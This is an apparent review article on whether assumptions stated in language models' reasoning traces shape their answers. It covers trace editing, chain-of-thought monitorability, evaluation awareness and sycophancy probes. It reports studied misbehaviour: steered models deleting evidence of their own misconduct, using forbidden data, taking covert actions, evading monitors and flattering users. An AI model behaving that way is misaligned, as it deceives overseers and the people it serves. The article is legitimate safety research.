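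Li, Shi and Li also found that most of a trace's effect on accuracy came from its last line. For two Qwen3 models, keeping only that line left accuracy within two points of the full trace, while removing it lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. So if someone editing the date trace changes "month first" to "day first" but leaves "so 6 May is a Wednesday" at the end, the model will probably still answer "Wednesday". The reading of the date would then appear to have no effect, although it may have led the model to write the last line.

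### Edits that models reject

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, let models go on reasoning after an edit, and the models mostly recovered. The researchers disrupted the traces of nine open-weight models at five points, by adding wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or the beginning of an unrelated line of thought. In most conditions, nearly all problems still got the right answer in at least five of eight continuations. After one invented fact about multiplying by nine, a model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the problem.

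This looks like the opposite of the Einstein result, though the models could continue reasoning in both experiments. The difference may be that a maths problem determines its answer, so a false step conflicts with the rest of the text, while a request for five great scientists can be met without Einstein.

If someone inserts "The user puts the day first" into a reasoning trace about 05/06/2026, a model that uses assumptions well would follow it, because it fits the date. The same model should reject "The user puts the month first" in a trace about 13/06/2026, which can only be day-first.

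Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, reports a similar split for an agent based on GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training. Reversing the logic of the first step left the answer essentially the same in 92% of general-knowledge cases and 96% of science cases, but in only 20% of maths cases. The evidence is thin, because the set-up describes 500 questions but the discussion mentions only 30 audited traces. The maths result also differs from that of von Recum and colleagues, perhaps because the models they tested had learned to check their work and GPT-4o had not.

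The choice of problems affects such rates too. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, so that any failure would be due to the edit. But those are presumably easier problems, and recovery on harder ones may be worse. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, worked out how a related filter, scoring only correctly answered questions, distorts measures of faithfulness. The distortion is

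gap = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where A is 1 if the answer changes as it should after an edit, and C is 1 if the original answer was correct. Suppose half the questions are easy, and a model gets 90% of them right and follows 90% of edits. On the hard half, it gets 50% right and follows 40% of edits. Suppose also that, within each half, following an edit has nothing to do with having been right. The model follows 65% of edits overall, but about 72% among the questions it got right. The covariance is 0.505 − 0.65 × 0.70 = 0.05, and dividing by 0.70 gives the same gap of about seven points.

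On their own arithmetic tasks, Pan and Pan found a positive gap for all four models, including a gap of 7.4 points for the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Neither weekday is the correct one for 05/06/2026, so an experimenter can count every trace without filtering.

### Which sentences matter?

An edit introduces a sentence that the model might never have written. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this by letting the model write the alternatives. At each sentence of a trace, they compared the final answers of 100 continuations that kept the sentence with those of 100 that replaced it with a newly sampled one. They counted only replacements that meant something different. The importance of a sentence is then

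D(p′ ‖ p) = sum over answers of p′(answer) × log(p′(answer) / p(answer))

where p is the distribution of answers with the sentence and p′ the distribution with different ones. Suppose that after "The user puts the month first" a model answers "Wednesday" 95% of the time, and after sentences with other meanings 40% of the time. Then D = 0.4 log(0.4/0.95) + 0.6 log(0.6/0.05), or about 1.15. If it answered "Wednesday" 95% of the time either way, D would be 0.

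The researchers analysed 20 traces from one 14-billion-parameter model on maths problems that it solved only some of the time. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt changed the final answer more than sentences that calculated. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. At first it was heading for 20, because each of the five base-16 digits converts to four binary digits. The right answer is 19, because the first of those 20 digits is a zero. In the thirteenth sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the chance of a correct answer rose sharply. The later calculations mattered less, because the model usually carried them out once it had that plan.

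The sentence about the month resembles a plan in that everything after it depends on it. But *Thought Anchors* provides little evidence about such sentences. The nearest category, parsing or restating the problem, made up 2.4% of the sentences. The method might also miss them because it used text similarity to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning. "The user puts the month first" and "The user puts the day first" differ by one word, so the filter could well treat them as the same and discard the comparison that matters.

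### Easy steps and hard steps

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) and *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (the evaluation organisation METR, August 2025) found that traces are more informative when a task is too hard to do without them. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal states behind this pattern in two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B.

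Boppana and colleagues tried to find out a model's final answer partway through its reasoning trace in three ways. They used a probe to read the model's internal states, prompted the model to answer at that point, and had a second language model, the monitor, read only the trace so far. If the first two methods identify the final answer long before the monitor does, the model has the answer but keeps writing as if it didn't, which they call performative reasoning.

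They compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the two rates was 0.417 on MMLU, an exam-style test that mostly needs recall. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, it was 0.012, so the trace revealed the answer about as fast as the model arrived at it. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Stopping the models when the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

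In the date trace, counting from 1 May to a weekday takes several steps, and a model may need to write them down. Choosing to read the month first takes one step, which the model may have done before it wrote anything. The model could use the trace to work out the weekday, while the sentence "The user puts the month first" only reports or embellishes a choice already made. So showing that a model needs its trace doesn't show that it needs that sentence.

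### Editing the reading of 05/06/2026

Hao and colleagues inserted instructions; Li, Shi and Li changed facts; and von Recum and colleagues disrupted solution steps. None of them edited a model's reading of an ambiguous request. That experiment would take little compute on an open-weight model, and the earlier results could guide its design.

The experimenter first checks, as in test 1, that the model knows both weekdays, then collects many traces in which the model states the month-first assumption before naming a weekday. They cut each trace right after the sentence stating the assumption, so that no later line contains "Wednesday", and have the model continue from three versions: one with the sentence unchanged, one with it changed to "The user puts the day first", and one with it deleted, so that the model can go on in any way. The edited sentence shouldn't include "5 June", because a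 model that only completes text could then pass by associating that date with "Friday".

Here are three possible outcomes, with invented figures for the share of "Friday" answers:

| Condition | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-first kept | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Changed to day-first | 92% | 92% | 8% |
| Sentence removed | 35% | 5% | 5% |

In outcome A, the answer follows the stated reading, and without the sentence the model often settles on the other date, so the sentence shapes the answer. In outcome B, the model changes its answer when the sentence is edited, but it would have answered "Wednesday" even without the original sentence, because the question had already led it to 6 May. The original sentence either reflected that reading or happened to match it. In outcome C, the sentence has almost no effect on the answer.

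Test 3 checks only whether changing the stated interpretation changes the answer, so A and B pass and C fails. An interpretation stated only after the answer can't pass. The Einstein result makes a pass likely for an open question like this one. A pass is less likely if the rest of the prompt contradicts the edited interpretation, if a later line still contains the old conclusion, or if the model interprets the date again from the original question.

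Outcome B is probably common for format defaults because models can reach easy answers early, but nobody seems to have measured how often it occurs. The experiments so far also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Hao and colleagues left out closed models because outsiders can't read their full traces. Without that access, experimenters can't edit the traces either.

### Notes or thoughts?

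Kambhampati and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, object to calling reasoning traces "thoughts". One reason for caution is that a model could write "Wait", "Let me check" or "I assume" only because people often write such words.

The results on doubt are mixed. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the model's expected answer. So the words seem to go with a real change in the internal state, at least at the level of whole responses. But the researchers got inconsistent results on whether the words and the shift came at the same moment.

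Von Recum and colleagues found that paraphrasing a trace without changing its mathematical content reduced accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including wrong steps and invented facts. If traces affected answers only through their meaning, a faithful paraphrase should do no harm. One explanation is that the paraphrases removed expressions of doubt. About 15% of sentences in ordinary traces expressed doubt, compared with about 8% of sentences that followed a paraphrase, and the models then checked themselves less. Someone who defends calling traces "thought" could reply that doubt is part of the meaning, so the paraphrases weren't faithful.

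Li, Shi and Li's results make a trace look more like notes than thought. On HotpotQA, the model did almost as well with a short summary of the relevant sentences as with its own trace, and on their harder set of questions it did slightly better with the summary. When people write down intermediate results and read them back, the notes aren't the thinking itself, but something written in them can still be an assumption if the person then works from it. Whether a reading written in a trace functions as a premise therefore doesn't depend on whether the trace counts as thought, and neither does the meaning of outcomes A, B and C.

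### When the reading drops out of the trace

Safety researchers care more about monitorability, meaning whether someone reading the trace can tell what the model is doing, than about whether each sentence had an effect. *Lie to Me* describes work in which models seemed faithful but were still hard to monitor because their traces left out key factors. A trace would leave out a key factor if it correctly counted from 1 May to Wednesday but never mentioned the date order.

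In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's finding of "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

OpenAI reported in its safety overview of Astra that the model could evade monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence came largely from tests that told it to try. The company had not seen Astra hide reasoning inside unrelated text, and it thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

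The limit to easier tasks fits the earlier findings on when models need their traces. Choosing a date order needs very little reasoning, so a capable model could omit that step from its trace without intending to hide it. A monitor would then see a correct count to Wednesday and no sign that the user might have meant Friday, and an experimenter would have no sentence about the date order to edit.

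## What happens when a model concludes that it is being tested?

A model may decide whether a date puts the day or the month first without mentioning it, but it is more likely to comment when the whole situation looks odd. In response to a strange request, models sometimes write that the user, the company and the emails in the prompt are probably invented and that somebody is testing the model. The prompt rarely shows whether this is true, and the right response can depend on it, so the conclusion fits the definition of an assumption. If the model reaches it from good evidence, it is also an inference. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" when a model states or internally represents that it is being tested. The term doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

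Even the date question can look like a test, because someone planning a party seldom offers four weekdays lettered A to D. A model that takes it for an exam question has a reason to pick one weekday, since exams have answer keys. With a real user, it has a reason to ask which date they mean.

### What the models write

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, in which Anthropic describes how it tested the model, contains several examples of evaluation awareness. In one, an automated auditor (an AI system that puts models through invented situations) played a user who kept voicing a strong political opinion and then dropping it as soon as the model raised a complication. The third time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that people don't change their minds like this, which was a good reason to suspect a test, and added, "I think you're testing me".

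In another example, the prompt cast the model as a researcher who could change Anthropic's systems without human oversight. In its trace, the model described this as a possible test or an attempt to trick it, and listed several "red flags". Anthropic comments that the suspicion was right but some of the reasons were strange. The model found it suspicious that it was working autonomously and could edit configuration files, but both are fairly common in real use of Claude, so they aren't evidence of a test.

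Usually the model wrote only that somebody was testing it, as a person might say to a difficult stranger, and didn't identify a formal safety evaluation. Some remarks during training were more specific, such as "This is a test of whether I will", followed by a list of misdeeds. Anthropic points out that a human reader would also have found most of these scenarios suspicious. The model made no such remarks in many less obvious scenarios.

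### How often they write it

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, both counted how often an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote, without being asked, that it was in a test. AISI later did the same for two newer models, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for those models.

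| Claude model | Tester | Wrote unprompted that it was in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | AISI | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 4 | AISI | 3.5% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | AISI | 16.6% |
| Opus 4.1 | Apollo Research | 22% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo Research | 58% |
| Opus 4.5 | AISI, later tests | 11.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | AISI, later tests | 2.3% |

How often a model mentions being tested depends heavily on the scenarios. Opus 4.1 did so in 1.6% of AISI's runs and 22% of Apollo's, so these rates are only worth comparing when they come from the same set of tests.

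Asking a model whether it is being tested can give a different result from counting how often it mentions tests unprompted. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests far more often than earlier models, but when AISI asked it to classify settings as tests or real use, it did about as well as they did. Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than Opus 4.5, but when AISI asked after an interaction, it identified the test 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. If the rates of identification and unprompted mention cover the same runs, then in at least 43% of them Opus 4.6 identified a test that it hadn't mentioned. But the question itself may have prompted the conclusion, as with the judgements about ambiguous questions.

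Needham and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, and Donnelly and colleagues report that the models scored well above chance. This shows that the models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so while working on another task.

The 2026 system cards show no steady trend in how often models say they are being tested. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 did so significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal states largely distinguished tests from real use. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary, notes that Opus 4.8 also did so more often than its recent predecessors, although data from one auditing tool suggested the opposite.

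OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a broader category, verbalised metagaming, which covers any reasoning in the trace about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI calls this oversight gaming only when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. The card lists evaluation awareness among the limits on OpenAI's evidence that Astra is well behaved.

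### Does the conclusion change what the model does?

Sonnet 4.5 rarely did anything harmful in runs where it wrote that it was in a test. Apollo likewise found that, in at least some cases, the model was more likely to be honest when its trace showed high awareness of being tested. Concluding that it was in a test may have caused the model to behave well. Alternatively, crude traps may be both easy to recognise and easy to resist, so the model could do both without one causing the other.

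Researchers can investigate this by editing the trace, as with the sentence about the date order. In a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that inserting or removing reasoning about evaluation changed the rate of covert actions. Knecht and colleagues (2026) made similar edits in open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. Donnelly and colleagues, who summarise both studies, don't explain the difference. It may arise because Schoen and colleagues measured actions, which have more room to change than answers to questions with one correct solution.

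Anthropic's researchers changed the internal state directly, by steering. They collected 14 directions in Sonnet 4.5's internal states that seemed related to being in a test. They made four of them by taking the difference between the model's states after two sentences. In one pair, one sentence described an AI being tested through a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user. The other ten were features, which are directions that a separately trained network had picked out. One of these features becomes active on false statements and made-up terms.

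The researchers then suppressed one direction at a time, at every token, while the model worked through scenarios in which it could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, no steering | Misbehaved, no steering | Misbehaved, most effective direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
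| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. For most directions, the model misbehaved in 1 to 5% of cases or not at all. Suppressing ten random features with the same strength reduced mentions of a test by less and caused no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model arbitrarily doesn't explain the result.

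The effect is modest. Even with the most effective direction suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the older Sonnet 4 did without any steering, so evaluation awareness can explain only part of the improvement. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the research sabotage scenarios. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. The honeypots also closely resembled scenarios used in training, so the final model may have behaved well on them partly because they were familiar.

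The steering doesn't seem to have erased the model's knowledge of the rules. In one audit, a company had marked a set of user data "do not use". Normally, Sonnet 4.5 refused to train a model on it and explained why. With the feature for fake or suspicious content suppressed, it wrote that using the data would violate the policy and then used it anyway.

Anthropic found no evidence that the model had a goal of fooling its evaluators. The company suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more salient. This fits the behaviour of the steered model, which mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. Another possibility is that some directions combine "this is a test" with "behave well", so that suppressing one suppresses both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because its sentence pairs didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't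 rule it out.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, with limited effects on other tests. Anthropic adds that asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users. Thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be hard to check. One way would be to suppress the same directions on requests from real users who tried to misuse the model. If refusals fell there too, suspecting a test would be useful outside tests.

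Results from other models vary more. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering test awareness changed safety-related behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models.

### When the model doesn't mention a test

In one honeypot, emails revealed that an AI assistant had been sharing company techniques with students and that a compliance scan might expose it. The assistant could delete the files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 refused, citing honesty and the company's interests, and didn't mention a test. When researchers suppressed the model's internal direction for testing, it did its routine work and deleted the files. An internal state related to testing may have contributed to the original refusal without appearing in the text. This is only one transcript, and Anthropic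 notes that the steering may have made the model reason less well.

The researchers also looked for unstated awareness without steering the model. They took ten responses to each of the 100 honeypots from the earlier version of the model, because the final version gave too few responses that didn't mention a test. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which ones were misaligned slightly better than chance. The features' activity therefore seems related to behaviour even in these responses, though it explains little of the variation.

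In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal states of six open-weight models with their statements. They used 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", to find a direction in each model's internal states that could score how test-like a prompt was. At the best layer in each model, a benchmark prompt scored as more test-like than a real user's message over 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to benchmark prompts contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The correlation between the internal score and whether a response showed awareness stayed below 0.19 in every model, close to what a random direction gives.

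Pushing the internal state towards "evaluator" still made the models mention tests more, raising the average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The state can therefore influence what a model writes without being what normally causes it to mention tests. The probe may also be partly detecting style, since benchmark prompts tend to be more polished than chat messages.

To test a method for detecting a model's unstated awareness of being evaluated, researchers need to know when the model is aware. Donnelly and colleagues tried to make this possible by building a model that marks its awareness. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen began adding the sign to its own answers, and it reasoned at length beforehand about whether the prompt was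 an evaluation. Further training removed most of that reasoning, but Qwen still added the sign.

When a system prompt identified the trained model as one of the company's models, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, the exam-style test, and on 14.8% of real users' messages. The researchers then tried to predict from the model's internal states whether it would use the sign. They tried ten probes and two newer methods, one that translates internal states into words and one that uses a second model to answer questions about them, but none predicted the sign reliably.

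This failure may be partly due to the sign itself. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model used the sign in 5.0% of runs, and in 94.3% when the system prompt added that the interaction was an evaluation. In a set of agent scenarios, the same addition raised the rate only from 0.2% to 0.4%. So on some kinds of task, the model rarely uses the sign even when it is told that it is being tested.

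A model's unstated awareness that it is being tested already affects what developers publish. Anthropic left full results for three families of scenarios out of its card for Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage from the card quoted by the programmer Willison. The model often wrote that it was in a test, and because the scenarios were variants of just three stories, Anthropic assumed that it also knew this when it didn't write it.

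### Taking something real for a test

Models can also mistake a real situation for a test. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three Claude models whose prompts described their setting as a simulation mistook real organisations' systems for part of the exercise, and only one stopped when it concluded that they were real.

The false premise came from the prompt, as with the museum's opening hours. Its effect was the opposite of the one seen in the honeypots, where concluding that the scene was a test was associated with refusing to do harm. In a security exercise, the same conclusion makes a harmful act look harmless. The effect of concluding "this is a test" therefore depends on what the model thinks it is supposed to do in the test, so saying that it is being tested isn't always a sign of caution.

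### Did models learn to write this from text about AI tests?

On the text-completion view, models often write that a scene is a test because similar scenes in their training text usually turn out to be tests. That text includes research papers, forum posts and fiction in which an AI system's makers tempt it with a seemingly unguarded chance to do wrong.

Some evidence supports this account of where the remarks come from. Anthropic tracked four features because they grew more active during post-training. One of them responds to writing about AI safety, and it was active while the model read a blackmail scenario. Heidari and colleagues found that the base versions of two Olmo3 models, trained only to predict text, already separated benchmark prompts from real messages to some degree. These base models showed signs of awareness that they were being tested in under 1% of their responses. After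 supervised fine-tuning, the models separated the two kinds of prompt better, and the rate rose to between 3% and 4%. The ability to distinguish tests from real messages therefore seems to come from learning to predict text, while the habit of mentioning tests seems to come largely from post-training.

The steering results show that more than wording is involved. In the honeypots, suppressing the related directions changed both the remark "this is a test" and the behaviour. In the case of the deleted files, it changed the behaviour although the original response contained no such remark. If a model had learned only to write the remark in certain places, suppression should have removed the remark and left the behaviour unchanged.

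A defender of the text-completion view could reply that characters who suspect a test usually behave well in the training text, so the remark and the good behaviour are likely to appear together. But this reply treats "the scene is a test" as a latent variable that affects several parts of the continuation. If a model's actions depend on an internal estimate of that variable, the model is doing more than pure text completion, which by definition involves no such estimate.

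The invented documents about § support a similar point. Qwen learned a rule about tests from them, which it could have learned as one more pattern of words. But to follow the rule, it also had to decide whether each new prompt was a test, and at first it did this by reasoning in its trace. That is closer to applying a premise than to repeating a phrase, although later training on benchmark questions may have linked some kinds of question directly to §.

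It is less clear that models have good reasons for concluding that they are being tested. Models have counted ordinary features of their work, such as access to configuration files, as signs of a test, and have kept treating the situation as a simulation after the evidence pointed to real systems, which suggests that they were not weighing the evidence.

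## Do models hold assumptions about the user that they never state?

Knowing whether a user is American or British helps in reading a date like 05/06/2026 correctly. A model could guess this from a message and interpret the date accordingly without ever mentioning the user's nationality. The guess would be an unstated assumption about the user.

Researchers first looked for these unstated assumptions with probes. In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues built a dashboard that showed users a chatbot's assumptions about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, as estimated by probes of its internal states. In a talk, co-author Viegas (2024) reported that the probe for socioeconomic status was 97% accurate, and asked whether such a probe had found "a world model or a word model". Given the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!", the probe classed the user as wealthy. The model may have inferred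 something about the user, or the probe may have detected only an association between Rolls-Royces and wealth.

Changing who owns the car would help to show whether a probe tracks the user's wealth or only responds to the word "Rolls-Royce". "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce" is weak evidence about the user's own money, so a probe that tracks the user's wealth should give a lower estimate than it does for "I own a Rolls-Royce". Similarly, a probe for nationality shouldn't class a user in Leeds as American because she complains about how an American colleague writes dates.

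### Beliefs that answers reveal

Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research lab, compared a model's internal states with its later behavior in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). In their example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. A model that gives the rate for the euro has treated the user as French, although the user could be a tourist.

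To measure what a model assumes about a user, Choi and colleagues added a question such as "Where can I renew my driver's license?" to a conversation, sampled several replies, and had another model judge which trait each reply took for granted. They call the result the model's revealed belief. For example, if a model answers "Friday" to "What weekday is 05/06/2026?", it has read the date as 5 June, with the day first. Models also have strong defaults, such as assuming that the user's country is the United States when nothing suggests otherwise. Choi and colleagues therefore kept a training example only if the information about the user had raised the probability of the trait above its default level.

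They then trained a decoder, a second model that takes in the first one's internal states and answers questions about the user in words. On real conversations with people who had reported their gender, the decoder named the right gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the model was asked directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, in 73% of cases, so it seems to pick up what the model takes for granted, including its mistakes. Changing internal states to alter what the decoder read from them also changed the model's later answers, but reliably only when the decoder read all layers at once.

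Some questions distorted the belief they were supposed to measure. When the researchers asked Llama 3.1 models to write a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found two questions that worked for gender in the 8-billion-parameter model, but every question they tried for other traits or for the 70-billion-parameter model was heavily biased.

*User Awareness in Frontier Models*, a later Transluce study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (August 2026), told models directly who the user was. It gave Claude an email address and a short note about the user, and varied only the person. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do. The drop was 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. Claude's reasoning mentioned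 the user's identity in only 118 of 14,066 trials. Some mentions may be missing because Anthropic makes only summaries of this model's reasoning available, but the effect on confidence was almost as large with reasoning switched off.

These are unstated influences, but the user's name isn't an assumption, since the prompt supplied it. Claude would be making an assumption if it went further and supposed, for example, that a safety researcher who asks about its behaviour must be testing it. Zhong and colleagues didn't establish whether it made any such assumption.

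### Asking a model what the user wants

What a person wants from a conversation is harder to check than their age or nationality, and it probably affects more replies. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm users too readily. For example, a user who is in the wrong asks "Am I in the wrong?", and the model reassures them. They suspected that models wrongly assume such users want comfort more than an honest assessment.

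Two prompts were used to ask models directly for their assumptions about the user. The open prompt tells a model to infer its top three "mental models" of the user, give each a probability, and then write its reply. When a user felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding, Llama-70B gave a probability of 0.5 to the user being hurt and seeking validation, 0.3 to being confused and seeking an explanation, and 0.2 to being angry and seeking empathy.

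The scored prompts instead give the model a fixed list of nine dimensions, and it rates each from 0 to 1 and explains the rating before it replies. Five of the dimensions come from a psychological classification of the support people seek. Cheng and colleagues added the other four because they expected them to matter for sycophancy. The table gives average scores on two of their six datasets. One contains posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and includes only posters who had. The other, WildChat, contains ordinary conversations with chatbots.

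| Dimension | Expected effect on sycophancy | Reddit posts | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks emotional support | raises | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Seeks company | raises | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Seeks to belong to a group | raises | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Seeks validation | raises | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| Is right | raises | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Knows more than the model about the situation | raises | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Seeks information and guidance | lowers | 0.76 | 0.74 |
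| Seeks practical help | lowers | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Seeks an objective view | lowers | 0.63 | 0.58 |

The models gave the Reddit posters high scores for wanting both information and validation, although the hypothesis might suggest high scores for validation alone.

The other datasets were 3,027 requests for personal advice, 800 messages about conflicts between people, trivia questions that sometimes include the user's right or wrong guess, and the questions with false presuppositions from Cancer-Myth. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the assumptions on the three personal datasets and in 2% of those on WildChat. The open prompt doesn't mention validation, so the idea can't have come from the researchers' list of dimensions. People who read a sample of 90 messages agreed moderately with the larger models' scores.

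Cheng and colleagues then compared the scores with the replies, which another model rated from 1 to 5 on how much they validated the user's feelings, how indirect they were, and how far they accepted the user's framing. The score for seeking emotional support had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the rating for validation, where 1 would mean that the two always put messages in the same order. The score for the user being right correlated at 0.47 with the rating for accepting the user's framing.

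A correlation of 0.62 is substantial, but it doesn't show that the assumption produced the reply. A distressed message is likely to get a high score for emotional support and a gentle reply even if neither affects the other. The models also wrote the scores before the reply in the same output, so they had "emotional support: 0.85" in context when they wrote it, which they wouldn't in an ordinary conversation.

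### Reading the scores from internal states

To find out whether the models' internal states contain this information, Cheng and colleagues trained probes. For each message, they averaged the internal states at one layer over all the tokens, which gives a single list of numbers, h. The probe predicts the score by

predicted score = v · h + b

where v is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product v · h multiplies the numbers in pairs and adds up the results. If h had only two numbers, 1 and 0.5, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 and b = 0.1, the predicted score would be 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.1, or 0.5. Training chooses v and b so that the predictions come close to the scores that a model gave.

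The probes accounted for an average of 64% of the variation in scores on unseen messages for Llama-70B and 50% for Llama-8B. Emotional support was the easiest to predict, at 91% for Llama-70B. Given one message scored above 0.7 and another below 0.3, the probes ranked the first higher 81 to 85% of the time on average for Llama-70B and 72 to 81% for Llama-8B, depending on which model had supplied the scores. Guessing would give 50%. Probes trained only on the advice requests did slightly worse but still worked on the other datasets.

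They also made two versions of each of 300 messages, one with an added sentence such as "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" and one with the same sentence containing "not". The scores differed in the expected direction for 61 of the 63 probes. A probe that reacted only to the words "emotional support" would have given both versions about the same score. This is better evidence than the Rolls-Royce example, though an explicit instruction is much easier for a model to register than a hint.

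Many of these probes predict scores given by a different model from the one being probed. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama-70B scored the messages, and the researchers trained probes on the states of both Llama models to predict each set of scores. For example, one probe predicts Gemini's score for emotional support from the states of Llama-70B. Its success shows that Llama-70B represents something about the message that would lead another reader to the same score, but not that Llama-70B has assumed the user wants support. Similarly, a probe could predict how a psychologist would rate a letter even if the model didn't share the psychologist's opinion.

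The problem is clearest in Llama-8B, where probes on the model's internal states predicted Llama-70B's scores better than Llama-8B's own (81% against 72%). Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of Llama-8B's answers. If they are right, Llama-8B's answers about the user are a poor guide to what its internal states contain.

### What steering changed

The same weights v serve for steering. While the model writes its reply, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to its internal states:

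steered h = h + α × v

Adding αv to h changes the probe's reading by α(v · v), because v · (h + αv) = v · h + α(v · v). The reading therefore goes up when α is positive and down when it is negative. In the two-number example, v · v is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so α = 1 moves the predicted score from 0.5 to 0.79. The experiment tests whether the replies change too.

Cheng and colleagues steered models at strengths (α) from −4 to 4. With all but three of the probes, steering towards the dimensions expected to raise sycophancy made replies more validating. It also made them more indirect. Steering towards wanting information or practical help made replies less validating, and models accepted the user's framing slightly less. The researchers report these effects mainly as rank correlations between α and the sycophancy rating, which measure how steadily the rating moved, not how far.

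Cheng and colleagues expected that steering towards an objective view would reduce sycophancy, but it made replies more indirect, with a rank correlation above 0.89 for all but one probe. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. They then left this dimension out of the group expected to lower sycophancy, so the summary for that group covers only the other two dimensions.

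The results were also uneven within the first group. Steering towards "the user is right" significantly increased acceptance of the user's framing with only three of the seven probes for that dimension, although the models' scores for it had correlated with that acceptance.

Outside personal matters, steering had weak and noisy effects on whether models went along with a wrong guess in a trivia question, and small effects on whether they corrected the false presuppositions in Cancer-Myth. Cheng and colleagues point out that steering can't supply medical knowledge that a model lacks. It could still help with the museum's closing time, which doesn't require such knowledge.

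For comparison, they also trained probes directly on the sycophancy ratings and steered with those. This changed sycophancy about as much as steering with the assumption probes did, but it lowered a general measure of reply quality by up to half, compared with about 10% at most for the assumption probes. They take this as a sign that the message leads the model to make assumptions, which then lead to the sycophantic reply, though the directions trained on sycophancy may simply have disturbed the models more.

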